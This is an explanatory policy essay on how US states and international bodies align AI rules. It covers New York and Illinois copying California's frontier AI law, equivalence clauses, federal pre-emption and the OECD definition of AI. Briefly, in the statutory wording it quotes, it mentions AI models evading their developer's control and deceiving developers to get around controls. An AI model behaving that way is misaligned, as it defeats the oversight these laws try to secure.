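# Regulatory synchronisation between jurisdictions as a tool for AI governance

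## What regulatory synchronisation is and how it differs from a treaty

On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a rewritten version of New York's AI safety law that closely tracks a law California had passed six months earlier, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). No treaty or federal statute required New York to follow California.

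Regulatory synchronisation is a jurisdiction's choice to match its rules to another's in date, definition or technical standard, without a treaty requiring it to. A jurisdiction here is any body with its own power to make law, such as a US state or the European Union. The practice is older than AI, and governments have matched their rules on share trading, bank capital and corporate tax in much the same way.

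Matching rules count as regulatory synchronisation only if the jurisdictions had no duty to adopt them. France and Germany are not synchronising when they both apply the EU's AI law, because the EU treaties oblige them to apply it. US states would not be synchronising either if Congress overrode their AI laws with a single federal one, because they would not have chosen the shared rule.

### Dates, definitions and technical standards

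A jurisdiction can match the date on which another's rule takes effect. Britain and the EU, for instance, have both chosen 11 October 2027 as the date from which share trades must settle within one business day. A jurisdiction can also match a definition, which determines whom or what a law covers. New York and California use the same words to describe the AI models their laws cover. Or it can match a technical standard, the detailed method or measurement by which people meet a duty. Bank supervisors in many countries have written into their own rules the capital formulas of the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that has no power to bind its members.

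In the banking example, the countries match their rules by adopting a common text that none of them wrote alone. This still counts as regulatory synchronisation, as long as each country adopts the text in order to have the same rule as the others.

In practice, jurisdictions can synchronise some of these objects and not others. New York adopted California's definitions but set a later start date. California's law applied from 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), while New York's amendments take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). For a year, a company that meets the definition in both states owes the duties only in California. The question of whether two jurisdictions have synchronised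 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which objects.

### Treaties, mutual recognition and equivalence clauses

Unlike a treaty, synchronisation creates no duty that one government owes to another. If New York's legislature changes its definitions next year, California has no legal grounds for complaint. This is the method's obvious weakness, but it lets governments act faster than they could by treaty.

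The main AI treaty gives an idea of how much faster synchronisation can be. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states concerned with human rights, adopted its convention on AI on 17 May 2024. It was the first legally binding international treaty on AI, and countries outside Europe may join (CAIDP, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024). By October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member state. The convention was therefore still not binding on anyone more than two years after it opened for signature. New York, by contrast, took a little over three months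 to move from its first text to the Californian one.

Synchronisation sometimes produces more similar rules than a treaty does. The convention lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. The Dutch Treaty Database records declarations by the EU and Norway that they will apply the convention's principles to companies, and one by Ukraine that it will take "other appropriate measures" instead. Parties to the same treaty may therefore have quite different rules for the same firm, whereas New York and California have whole paragraphs of their laws in common without any obligation to each other.

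Under mutual recognition, each side keeps its own rules and accepts products or tests approved under the other's. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* examines the standard examples: the EU's internal market, the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand, and a 1998 agreement between the United States and the EU. The two sets of rules can differ to any extent, provided each side trusts the other's. In practice, the two sides often match some of their rules first. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a scheme under which governments accept one another's chemical safety tests. In *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?*, the OECD estimates that the scheme saves more than 309 million euros a year, partly through fewer tests and partly through common testing tools.

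An equivalence clause treats compliance with another jurisdiction's rule as compliance with one's own, and a jurisdiction can enact one by itself. California's Senate Bill 53, listed in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains one for reporting serious AI incidents. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. Once a developer declares that it will follow the federal rule, California deems it compliant as long as it meets that rule, and treats a breach of the federal rule as a breach of state law. If the federal rule later becomes weaker than California's, the Office must withdraw the designation.

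New York copied this clause too, but added a condition. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the developer to send the state copies of whatever it reports to federal authorities. Both states' clauses apply only to federal reports. Neither state accepts a report made to the other, so a developer covered by both laws has to report the same incident twice, even though the laws define an incident in the same way.

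Two further devices are used in finance and tax. A level-playing-field clause lets a regulator delay or soften a rule if foreign competitors do not face the same one. A backstop lets participating jurisdictions impose the common requirement on firms from places that have not adopted it, which tends to weaken the incentive to stay out.

### How interoperability differs

Much of the writing on AI policy uses a related term, regulatory interoperability. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) defines it as "the intentional overlap and consistency between rules" and gives it three purposes: to ease international trade, to lower barriers for new firms, and to stop multinational companies from choosing the most convenient regulator. The paper treats overlap, similarity, harmonisation and interoperability as effectively the same thing, a simpler set of rules.

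Under that definition, interoperability is intentional, as synchronisation is. But interoperability is a condition of a set of rules, which governments may reach by treaty, recognition, voluntary codes or copying, whereas synchronisation is a single act by one jurisdiction. Interoperability also does not require rules to be the same. Faveri and colleagues compare it to the standard shipping container, which can travel through countries with different speed limits and driving sides because no country insists on a size that the others cannot carry. The double filing in New York and California is the reverse case, where the wording of the rules matches but a report filed in one state does not satisfy the other's requirement.

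Faveri and colleagues also include good purposes in their definition. Synchronisation is the narrower term, and I prefer it partly because it doesn't imply any purpose. It covers a government that postpones a safety law because its neighbour has postponed one, as well as a government that copies a strict rule.

The OECD's formal definition of regulatory co-operation refers to an agreement or arrangement "between countries", but the OECD also includes unilateral action, such as directly adopting another jurisdiction's regulations. It adds that its reasoning may apply equally to states within a federation. Synchronisation is at the unilateral end of the range of co-operation the OECD describes.

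### When a match counts as deliberate

Two jurisdictions can have similar laws even if neither tried to match the other. Their legislatures may have independently reached the same answer to the same problem, or both may have written into law what companies already do. For example, California's legislature found that the major AI developers were already publishing safety frameworks as a practice, so a second state that required such frameworks might be following the companies rather than California. A company may also find it cheaper to obey the strictest rule everywhere, which makes its conduct uniform but leaves the laws as different as before.

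So similar rules alone do not pass. There has to be a match and also at least one of the following pieces of evidence:

- an official reason that mentions the other jurisdiction's rule;
- a text that copies the other rule or refers to it;
- a date that a government moved in response to the other's.

New York passes the first two tests. In a statement quoted by Government Technology, Governor Hochul said that the law builds on California's framework and creates "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". The findings in the New York State Senate text also credit AI with advances in "wildfire forecasting and prevention", a phrase taken from California's law.

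Copied wording is the strongest of the three kinds of evidence, though both texts could come from a common draft. Stated reasons are weaker, since a politician may cite other countries to excuse a decision made for domestic reasons. A moved date is the most ambiguous, because governments also postpone rules when nobody is ready for them. The test will miss officials who match a foreign rule without saying so. That seems acceptable, given how easy it is to mistake any two laws on the same subject for coordinated ones.

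### The AI terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators need a more exact definition, so they usually set a compute threshold, based on the total amount of arithmetic a computer performs while the model learns from data. This training computation is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. California and New York both set the threshold at more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, integer or floating-point, which would take a little over three years on a machine that did a billion billion operations a second. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer.

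A compute threshold determines which models a law covers, but it does not measure what a model can do. An evaluation threshold is a test result or demonstrated capability at which a developer must add safeguards, notify someone or hold back a model. In California, developers set their own evaluation thresholds. The law requires any frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. In the text reproduced by AGORA, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon or escape from the developer's control. The law does not specify how much risk is too much. The California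 Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, is far broader. It sorts AI systems by risk, puts heavy duties on high-risk ones, and sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. Those developers can show compliance through the voluntary EU Code of Practice. For high-risk systems, the equivalent route is technical standards. Faveri and colleagues explain that the European Commission has asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards, and that a system that meets them will be presumed to comply with the Act. A government elsewhere that wanted to match the EU could therefore copy the Act, or just refer to the Code or the standards.

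### Why governments consider it

The same few developers sell the same models in many jurisdictions, so one release can fall under a dozen laws. New York's law, for example, covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, which includes almost any model that New Yorkers can use, wherever the developer trained it.

The OECD divides the resulting costs into finding out which rules apply, adapting the product to them, and proving compliance to each authority. A shared definition makes it easier to find out which rules apply and sometimes to adapt the product, but it does little to reduce the cost of proving compliance, as the double filing shows. Estimates of the total cost are uncertain. The OECD repeats a figure of 5 to 10 per cent of annual turnover for financial institutions, but puts the word "perceived" in quotation marks. When Hochul first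 signed the law, the trade group Tech:NYC (2025) nevertheless praised the alignment with California for "reducing patchwork policy" in the absence of federal action.

Governments have their own reasons to synchronise. They may fear that developers will move to the laxest regulator. They may also lack the staff to draft rules for a technology that few officials understand, and they can copy a neighbour's statute for free. Some also want other jurisdictions to copy them. Governor Gavin Newsom presented California's law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The alternative, a treaty, may take years to bind anyone, as the Council of Europe's convention shows.

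The drawback, as the OECD describes it, is distance from a jurisdiction's own regulatory optimum. A jurisdiction that copies a rule also copies its gaps. California's legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller developers, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and need further legislation, so a state that borrows California's definitions leaves the same gap. Copies also become outdated when the original changes. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, and its recommendations must follow any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. This is a standing instruction to synchronise with the federal government, but it does not require California to wait for New York.

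Every case of matching therefore raises some of the same questions. What did the governments match, who moved first, and what reason did the follower give? Did the match last once one side had cause to change its mind? Did people in the jurisdiction that moved get more protection, less, or the same protection later? For frontier models, a further question is whether governments can align compute thresholds, evaluation thresholds and incident reports this way when none of them can make the others stay aligned.

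## How New York and Illinois followed California's frontier AI law

New York's Legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California's passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). The RAISE Act's Senate sponsor announced that chamber's vote in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025). California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. Within six months New York had replaced its text with one based on California's, and in July 2026 Illinois enacted a third law that borrowed from both.

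### How New York replaced its bill

The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed, printed as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred large developers from releasing any frontier model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain causes. Large developers also had to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. A company counted as a large developer if it had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million on computing for such training. The bill could also cover cheaper models made by knowledge distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output.

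The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework on ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its use of outside testers and the security of its unreleased models. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. About every three months, it must send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but the law does not set minimum commitments for the framework or ban any release.

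A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators later pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul sent legislators a draft that, according to City & State (2025), replaced the entire text of the RAISE Act with language taken almost word for word from SB 53. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that AI companies had been urging a closer match with California. The sponsors had wanted a stronger law than California's, and at first neither they nor Hochul would compromise. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December, after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Andrew Gounardes, the Senate sponsor, introduced the amending act, S8828, on 8 January 2026. The same day, Newsom told Californians that New York had "adopted our approach".

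Hochul signed S8828 on 27 March. The stricter June 2025 text was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, and San Francisco Public Press (2026) gave 19 March as the deadline for replacing it. That text may therefore technically have been in force for about a week.

### The copied wording

The borrowing is plain when the three texts are side by side.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, S8828 | Illinois, SB 315 |
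|---|---|---|---|
| Opening finding | "California is leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research" | "New York is leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research" | No findings |
| One kind of catastrophic risk | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" |
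| What a framework does | "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten subjects | "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" them | "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" them |
| Alternative schedule for reports on internal use | "specified by the large frontier developer" | "requested by the large frontier developer" and "agreed upon by the office" | "specified by the large frontier developer" and "agreed upon by the Agency" |

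The last row suggests that the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* was drafted from both earlier laws. It keeps California's "specified" and adds New York's requirement that the regulator agree. It also adopts New York's shorter reporting deadline, its higher fines for repeat violations and its rule that large developers register with the state and pay towards the cost of supervision. New York's law penalises anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without registering, but defines only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". The version of the Act that the Illinois Senate passed repeats this mistake.

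Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The Daily Herald described the law as modelled on California's and New York's, and quoted Pritzker as saying that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation".

### The three laws compared

The table includes the RAISE Act of June 2025, which S8828 repealed, because it shows how far New York moved.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, June 2025 | New York, as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
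|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Same revenue test as California | Same revenue test as California |
| Published framework | Yes | Safety and security protocol | Yes, "in detail" | Yes |
| Ban on unsafe release | No | Yes | No | No |
| Independent audit | No | No | No | Every year |
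| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services | Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 |

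In all three states the attorney general brings the lawsuits.

New York's change from a spending test to a revenue test altered which companies its law covers. Under the June 2025 text, a company that had spent $100 million on training was a large developer even if it had sold nothing. Under California's test, which replaced it, a company has the full duties only if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish a short report on each new model and notify the state of serious incidents, but only large frontier developers can be fined for failing to do so. New York and Illinois both copied that limit. A well-funded start-up could therefore train a model as capable as any on the market and not be fined for concealing a serious incident.

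The revenue test has a practical advantage because companies already record their revenue. Under the June 2025 text, each developer had to estimate its computing costs from average cloud prices.

New York's legislators won some concessions in the negotiations. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) lists a shorter reporting deadline, the words "in detail" and "handles", and the new office. The office is probably the most important of these because it can write regulations, including extra reporting and publication requirements. Cooley notes that California's agency has no similar power. New York could therefore tighten its rules without passing another statute. However, the amended RAISE Act omits SB 53's ban on developers retaliating against employees who report dangers, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* points out. Illinois did include a ban on such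 retaliation.

The rewriting has confused even specialists. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still attributes the 100-casualty and $100 million tests to New York, although S8828 had removed them. Cooley writes that the amendment dropped an audit requirement, but the text that passed in June 2025 had none. An earlier draft did include one, and an industry letter objected to it (R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*), so legislators must have removed it before the vote. California's legislators had also cut audits from SB 53 late in its passage, according to San Francisco Public Press.

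### What Illinois added

Illinois enacted an audit requirement that California and New York had both considered and dropped. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework section, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

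The auditor required by Illinois checks whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is adequate, so a company can pass by following a weak one. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had criticised California's SB 53 for lacking both a systematic check on compliance and any minimum standard. It wrote that SB 53 does not require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already on the market. Illinois added the compliance check but did not set a minimum standard.

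### How the equivalence clauses work

All three laws let a developer meet some state duties by following a federal rule. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* describes the same basic procedure in each. The state designates a federal rule that is equivalent to or stricter than its own, and the developer declares that it will follow that rule. A breach of the federal rule then counts as a breach of state law. If the federal rule later stops qualifying, California and New York must revoke the designation, and Illinois must update its guidance.

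The clauses differ in how much of the state law a federal rule can replace. In California and New York, it can replace only the duty to report critical safety incidents. The requirements for frameworks and transparency reports still apply, as does the ban on misleading statements. In Illinois, a federal rule can replace the whole Act, including its framework and audit requirements, but only if it has equivalent provisions on incident reporting and catastrophic risk and requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

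If a federal agency only required developers to report incidents within 15 days, California could accept that rule because its own deadline is the same. New York would probably have to refuse it because its deadline is 72 hours. Illinois would have to refuse it regardless of the deadline because the rule doesn't require audits. The same federal rule could count as equivalent in one state but not another, even though the three states' clauses share most of their wording.

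Illinois's clause also leaves some issues unresolved. It requires the agency to designate at least one federal rule, but Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law when Morrison Foerster reviewed the clauses. Because a designated rule can replace the whole Act, it might also replace the protection for whistleblowers, which none of the conditions mentions. However, a court might read the clause more narrowly, because a developer is compliant only "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard.

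OpenAI had asked California for a much wider clause. On 11 August 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane, urged Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had announced the week before that it intended to sign the Code. Lehane argued that the Code already imposed requirements similar to those California was considering, and that national bodies, unlike any state, could run tests involving classified or sensitive information.

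The final text of SB 53 has no equivalence route for the EU Code. It recognises federal rules, but only for incident reports, and a voluntary agreement with a federal agency would not obviously count as a law, regulation or guidance document. Lehane's proposal would have made a signature enough, whereas under SB 53 a developer relying on a federal rule has to comply with it and breaks state law if it doesn't. The Code may still be useful in California, because a framework must describe how the developer incorporates international standards. A company could write one document with both the Code and SB 53 in mind, but it would still have to meet all of SB 53's requirements.

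### California's yearly review of its definitions

California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027, so the compute threshold and the revenue test are open to revision. The review does not cover the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident.

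The department's recommendations must follow a federal definition that fits the law's purposes, but the department only has to consider similar thresholds in international standards. It must also consider whether a developer can tell before training begins that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. The recommendations go to the Legislature, which does not have to adopt them.

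New York and Illinois copied the wording of California's definitions instead of referring to the Californian statute, so their definitions would not change if California amended its own. Each of the two states has its own reporting cycle, with New York's office first reporting on possible updates on 1 January 2028 and Illinois's agency required to do so by 1 January 2029. If California changed its definitions in 2027, the three laws could differ for a year or two before the other regulators were due to comment. An Illinois bill of February 2026 with the same title as SB 315 would have set up a separate review of definitions and a public computing cluster like the one California plans, but SB 315 included neither when it left the Senate.

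California's early decisions may still spread informally. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that the state's choices about which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks must be will matter well beyond its borders.

### Mirror laws or stricter laws

Chris Lehane calls the states' approach "reverse federalism". In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Lehane argues that states should pass laws that "mirror one another" until they amount to a national standard, which Congress can then adopt. These laws should all require a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. Lehane warns that going further could lead to "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws that would take money away from safety work, especially at small companies.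 Lehane also wants states to leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts.

The rival strategy is for each state to start from the last one's law and add to it. Its clearest advocates are the New York sponsors. Assembly member Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act with Gounardes, said after the deal that SB 53 was "merely a first step". Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, and San Francisco Public Press found that it also spent $200,000 on lobbying to influence the bill. But backing one state's law does not necessarily mean wanting the next state's to be stricter.

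Illinois's audit requirement fits both strategies. It made the law stricter than those it was modelled on, and nine days after Pritzker signed it, Lehane listed audits among the essential elements. The core requirements of reverse federalism can therefore expand, and the practical disagreement is over who decides what they include. New York's original ban on unsafe releases is not on Lehane's list, so reviving it in a fourth state would presumably count as policy creep.

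Lawyers disagree about how uniform the three states' laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the statutes as "substantially harmonized" and as a de facto national standard, while Levi and colleagues describe them as an "emerging patchwork". A developer can use one framework for all three states, which supports the first view, but it has to notify three regulators after an accident, which might support the second.

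### Whether copying weakened New York's law

New York's final law was clearly weaker than the bill legislators had passed. It cut the fines by 90 per cent and dropped both the ban on unsafe releases and the distillation clause, which sponsors had included partly to cover the Chinese developer DeepSeek. San Francisco Public Press estimates that the provisions New York copied from California are about 95 per cent the same, and attributes the result to a lobbying campaign in both states. One group, Leading the Future, had more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and ran advertisements against Bores. A spokesperson for Hochul replied that donations do not affect the governor's decisions.

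Critics worry most about a change to the rules on stolen models. Under the June 2025 text, a developer had to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended law, it must report the theft only if it leads to death or injury. California's legislators had made the same change to SB 53 shortly before passing it. By copying the Californian text, New York adopted a concession that Gounardes had tried to avoid. A developer must still report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been hurt. San Francisco Public Press therefore goes too far in describing the new system as reporting only after a disaster.

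Another objection is that the copy adds very little, because the big developers already had these duties in California. One source told Issie Lapowsky, who reported on Hochul's draft for the publication Transformer, that signing it would differ little from vetoing it. Another source feared that a law meant as a floor would "suddenly become the ceiling".

The sponsors defend the deal on the grounds that it got a law enacted. Hochul initially treated her draft as a final offer, and Newsom had vetoed a stricter Californian bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that he was happy with the outcome but would try again on the points he had lost. Nobody can know whether Hochul would have vetoed the original bill, which had 84 per cent support in polls, making a veto awkward. But SB 53 gave her an alternative that she could present as national leadership, and legislators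 who wanted any law at all had little to bargain with.

The criticism that New York's law is redundant seems the weaker one. The state's attorney general can now sue under it, and a regulator with rule-making power will receive the reports. The law might also survive if a court struck down California's SB 53 for burdening trade between states, because it applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks that limit gives it a better chance under the Dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that restricts such burdens.

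### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override all three laws through pre-emption. Pre-emption is express when a federal statute explicitly displaces state law, and implied when a court finds that federal and state law cannot operate together. Morrison Foerster thinks the equivalence clauses make implied pre-emption less likely because they let state regulators remove a conflict themselves. The clauses would not protect the state laws from express pre-emption.

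Federal efforts to pre-empt state AI laws were under way before Hochul signed the RAISE Act and have continued since. In November 2025 Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to block states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). President Donald Trump then issued an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over these laws and tied some federal funding to whether states enforced them. By March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to pre-empt them.

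Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the most detailed proposal on 4 June 2026. Their draft bill would suspend state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The suspension would cover laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), which would seem to include the California, New York and Illinois laws. In exchange, the federal government would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, more often than Illinois does. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Lehane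 called it a productive step forward. Illinois enacted its law a month later, despite the Trump administration's opposition to state regulation of AI developers.

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a pre-emption law. The privacy group EPIC was contesting each federal attempt, arguing that no president or agency can cancel a state statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Smith (2026) argues in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the Democrats' gains in the November elections will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

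Congress could adopt SB 53 itself as the federal standard, and some people have already suggested it as a national model. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that Congress might then lock in a text that California can revise in any year but Congress may take many years to amend. Pre-emption would also take away the states' power, under the equivalence clauses, to decide whether a federal rule is good enough. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would do this for three years.

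### Why states are an easier case than countries

American states can copy one another's laws more easily than countries can. Their legislatures work in the same language and in similar legal systems, so New York can reuse a paragraph of California law after changing little more than the names of the state and the agency. All three governors who signed these laws are Democrats, and each could present the law as a response to federal inaction. None of them had to worry that a neighbouring state would gain a military advantage, or to decide how the rules should treat a foreign government's own developers.

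Copying SB 53 also imposed few new costs on the largest developers, which were already subject to it, so New York and Illinois had little reason to fear that they would leave. A country that adopted the same rules, by contrast, might be the first to impose them on its own companies.

The most important difference between these states and countries is that the states share a federal government. Its threat to override state laws gave them a reason to agree on a text that Congress might adopt. The federal government was also a neutral party they could defer to, which is why all three equivalence clauses recognise federal rules and none recognises another state's. The states still ended up with different start dates, reporting deadlines and audit requirements. Countries have no shared government above them, so each would have to decide whether to accept a foreign authority's rules. California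 did not accept the EU Code when OpenAI proposed that it do so.

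## A shared definition of AI and the attempt at common technical standards

The OECD's two-sentence definition of an "AI system" is probably the text in AI law most widely copied across national borders. OECD members revised it in November 2023, a month before EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act. Governments can adopt the definition easily because it does not by itself oblige a company to do anything. They have found it much harder to agree on technical standards, which specify how a company can meet a duty.

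### The OECD definition and its copies

The OECD agreed its first definition of AI in 2019, as part of its non-binding AI principles. That definition covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of "human-defined" objectives. The OECD's *What is AI?* sets out the 2023 changes. Member countries removed "human-defined" because a system can absorb objectives from its training data that its engineers do not know about. They added "content" to the list of outputs, which makes clear that text and image generators count. They also put inference, the step from inputs to outputs, at the centre of the definition.

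The table compares the revised text with Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act, the Council of Europe's AI convention and two US state laws, California's SB 53 and the version of Colorado's SB 24-205 that legislators passed in 2024. Faveri and colleagues describe the Colorado law as the first comprehensive state AI law for the private sector.

| | Inference | Outputs listed | Autonomy | Adaptiveness after deployment |
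|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2023 | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Systems "vary" | Systems "vary" |
| EU AI Act | Same words | Same four | System is "designed to operate with varying levels" of it | System "may exhibit" it |
| Council of Europe | Same words | Same four | As OECD | As OECD |
| Colorado, 2024 | "infers from the inputs the system receives how to generate outputs" | Same four, in alphabetical order | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
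| California, SB 53 | "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs" | None | System "varies in its level of autonomy" | Not mentioned |

Some of the small differences between the definitions matter. In the OECD text, autonomy is one way in which AI systems differ. The EU moved the word into the main definition, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat some autonomy as a necessary condition, so a system that people operate entirely by hand is not an AI system in the EU. California uses the OECD's description of a system to define an "artificial intelligence model", although the OECD regards a model as only one component of a system.

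Some copies of the OECD's definition of AI are already out of date. A US federal statute of 2020 adopted the 2019 wording and still uses it, although the OECD has since dropped "human-defined" before "objectives" and added "content".

The EU deliberately matched its definition of AI to the OECD's. Recital 12 of the AI Act calls for a definition "closely aligned with the work of international organisations working on AI", partly to encourage international convergence. The recital does not name the OECD, but the Commission's guidelines cite the OECD's explanatory memorandum on the definition. The explanatory report on the Council of Europe's convention explicitly identifies the OECD's revised text as the source of the convention's definition and gives international harmonisation as a reason for using it.

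It is less clear whether the EU followed the OECD or the reverse. Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the OECD revised its text in anticipation of the EU using it. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, relied on a list of techniques, which EU legislators later replaced with the OECD's approach. But that draft already listed "content" among the outputs of AI systems, more than two years before the OECD added the word. The two texts seem to have converged while officials were still negotiating both. An OECD explanation reposted by The Living Library gives the purpose as interoperability across jurisdictions, which a common definition would allow if all governments accepted it.

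### Where the shared words stop working

The agreement does not extend to simple systems. The Commission published its guidelines in February 2025 and formally adopted them in July. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they are the best available indication of how regulators will read it.

Recital 12 excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The guidelines also exclude some systems even though they can infer "in a narrow manner". These are certain aids to mathematical optimisation, basic data processing, classical heuristics (rules of thumb for finding approximate solutions) and simple prediction systems.

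The guidelines give a chess program as an example of a system that is not AI. The program searches through possible moves and scores positions without learning from data. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked broadly like this. Yet the OECD uses Deep Blue to illustrate how symbolic AI works, and credits its good moves to a "prodigious ability to reason about future trajectories in the game". The two bodies therefore share a definition but disagree about whether it covers a system like Deep Blue. The guidelines are also inconsistent, because an earlier passage lists search methods among the techniques that make a system AI.

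A bank's credit score is a more serious test of a definition of AI than a chess program, because applicants may need legal protection. The bank might use logistic regression, a statistical method that assigns a weight to each fact about an applicant, such as income or missed payments. A computer chooses the weights that best fit the bank's past loans, and the score is the estimated probability that the applicant will default.

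There is a good case under the guidelines that this is an AI system. It learns from labelled examples, which is how the Commission describes supervised learning, and one of the Commission's examples is fraud detection trained on labelled transactions. But the guidelines also mention logistic regression in the passage on excluded optimisation methods, which is so badly worded that it might exclude regression itself or only tools that speed it up. They also treat many years of established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing, and lenders have used regression for decades.

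The answer is clearer if the bank simply assigns each applicant the average default rate for their postcode. The Commission would leave that tool outside the Act because it resembles the Commission's examples of simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

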